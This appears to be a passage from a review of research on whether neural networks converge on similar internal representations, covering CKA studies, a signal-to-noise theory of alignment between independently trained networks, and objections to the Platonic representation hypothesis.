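Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 sets of images. For each set, they calculated the CKA of all 2,016 pairs of models and checked whether the pairs that were most similar on one set were also most similar on another. The average correlation between sets was 0.756. The ranking of model pairs carries over fairly well between sets of ordinary photographs, but much less well from those to images of aircraft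 or medical scans.

The training objective had the largest effect, while architecture and model size had smaller ones. The pattern of similarities was most consistent for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels. It was least consistent between models trained to classify images and image-text models, which are trained to match images with text. Image-text models were the most similar to one another, whatever their architecture. However, only image-text models had learned from the largest datasets, so the comparison could not fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

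The link between accuracy and similarity also depended on the images. For sets of images of a single subject, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy usually had similar geometries. For ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, many pairs of accurate models had low similarity. There may be more ways to classify varied photographs correctly, since a model can recognise an object from its background as well as its shape.

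Experiments that control how models are trained can separate causes more clearly. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) examined how similarity between two models depends on overlap in their training datasets and tasks. More overlap of either kind went with higher similarity, and combining the two had the strongest effect. This matters for the comparison of pictures and captions because large models often learn from overlapping collections of web pages.

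Two networks can also develop similar internal states without sharing any training examples. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on separate data from the same source. In the simplest version, each example has d inputs, and its target is a weighted sum of those inputs plus random noise. The weights are the same for every example, and a linear network with one hidden layer has to learn them from n examples.

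After training, the hidden layer of each network varies along a single line, so one correlation, ρ, describes how well two networks agree. Let S be the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the noise, and let a = n/d. For large networks and datasets,

ρ = S / (S + 1/(a − 1)) if a > 1,

ρ = aS / (S + 1/(1 − a)) if a < 1.

With 200 inputs, the formula gives:

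| Training examples | ρ when S = 1 | ρ when S = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 220 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 2,200 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Cleaner data always increase the agreement between two networks, but more data don't always do so. When each network has exactly as many examples as inputs, only one set of weights fits every example, including its noise. Each network then learns so much noise from its own examples that the two have nothing in common. With many more examples, the noise averages out and both networks approach the true weights.

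Umar and Laio found a similar dip in networks with ReLU units, although agreement did not fall to zero. They found it again in image classifiers when they varied the number of training photographs. The two classifiers in each pair learned from separate photographs, and wrong labels served as noise. Some groups of networks with the same error on new data differed in internal agreement, and some groups performed better than others but agreed less.

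These results help explain why larger training sets might make networks converge. They also show that networks can converge without training on the same examples, although these networks shared a task, an architecture and a source of data. The theory covers only networks of identical design with one kind of input, so it doesn't explain why a language model would converge with a vision model.

The evidence on architecture is less clear. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), Usama and Chang compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. Untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, while trained models averaged only 0.612. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the apparent convergence comes from architecture. But they used ordinary CKA without correcting for bias, and with 800 problems and layers of 3,000 units, even unrelated random data would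 score about 0.79. The untrained models' high score may reflect this bias more than architecture. The evidence for architecture's influence is stronger in recurrent networks, whose geometries grouped by architecture even after training.

Every score also depends on the inputs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that an internal state depends on both the model and the input, so the models alone are unlikely to explain why two sets of states agree. Koepke and colleagues' larger sets show how much the inputs can matter, since the models stayed the same and only the available neighbours changed.

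### A common solution or shared circumstances

Supporters of the Platonic hypothesis can point to agreement between models that is hard to explain by any single shared cause. Vision and language models receive different inputs and learn different tasks, yet every pair in You and colleagues' study agreed more than expected by chance. The hypothesis also has some support outside pictures and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) applies it to world models, which predict how a scene will change. For several pairs of good models, the researchers could connect part of one model to part of another with a simple mapping and still use the result for planning. Other pairs were less compatible, depending on their architecture. This test shows that one model can use another's information, but it doesn't show that their distances match, because a simple mapping could also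 turn network X into network Z.

Shared circumstances can also explain much of this evidence. Internet text and pictures cover many of the same things, so any competent model will group dogs with dogs and cars with cars. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that researchers tend to build systems that imitate people and to choose designs that suit the available hardware. Models could therefore become alike because their developers make similar choices, even if other good solutions exist.

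In three of the four subjects Usama and Chang tested, models agreed more on hard problems, which few of them solved, than on easy ones, which most of them solved. If successful models converge because they have found the same solution, they should agree most on the problems they solve. Across all subjects, CKA was 0.897 on hard problems and 0.830 on easy ones. The neighbour score, which hardly depends on width, was also higher on hard problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584. Only in mathematics was agreement higher on easy problems, with a CKA of 0.89 compared with 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so successful models must use similar ones, while other subjects allow several. That would fit Huh and colleagues' argument that demanding tasks leave fewer solutions, but Usama and Chang proposed it only after seeing the results.

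There is also a philosophical objection, which would apply even if the scores were much higher. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations between systems cannot solve the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state occurs in response to horses and to cows seen in poor light. It might represent "horse" and be mistaken about the cows, or it might represent "horse or cow in poor light" and be correct every time. Two networks could agree perfectly about when the state occurs without showing which it represents. The objection applies to the claim that convergence reveals a shared reality, but not to the more modest claim that networks learn similar statistics.

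The most recent reply, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), replaces the search for a single answer to whether networks converge with a lattice of criteria for agreement, a structure that records which criteria imply which others. It describes what two models share by all the criteria they satisfy. For independently trained models, the training procedure and the objective determine which criteria they satisfy reliably. One of the paper's theorems concerns linear autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input from a hidden layer. As with networks X and Z, correct outputs alone do not fix the distances. The training procedure selects one of the possible arrangements of the hidden layer, and so determines whether the distances agree from one run to the next.
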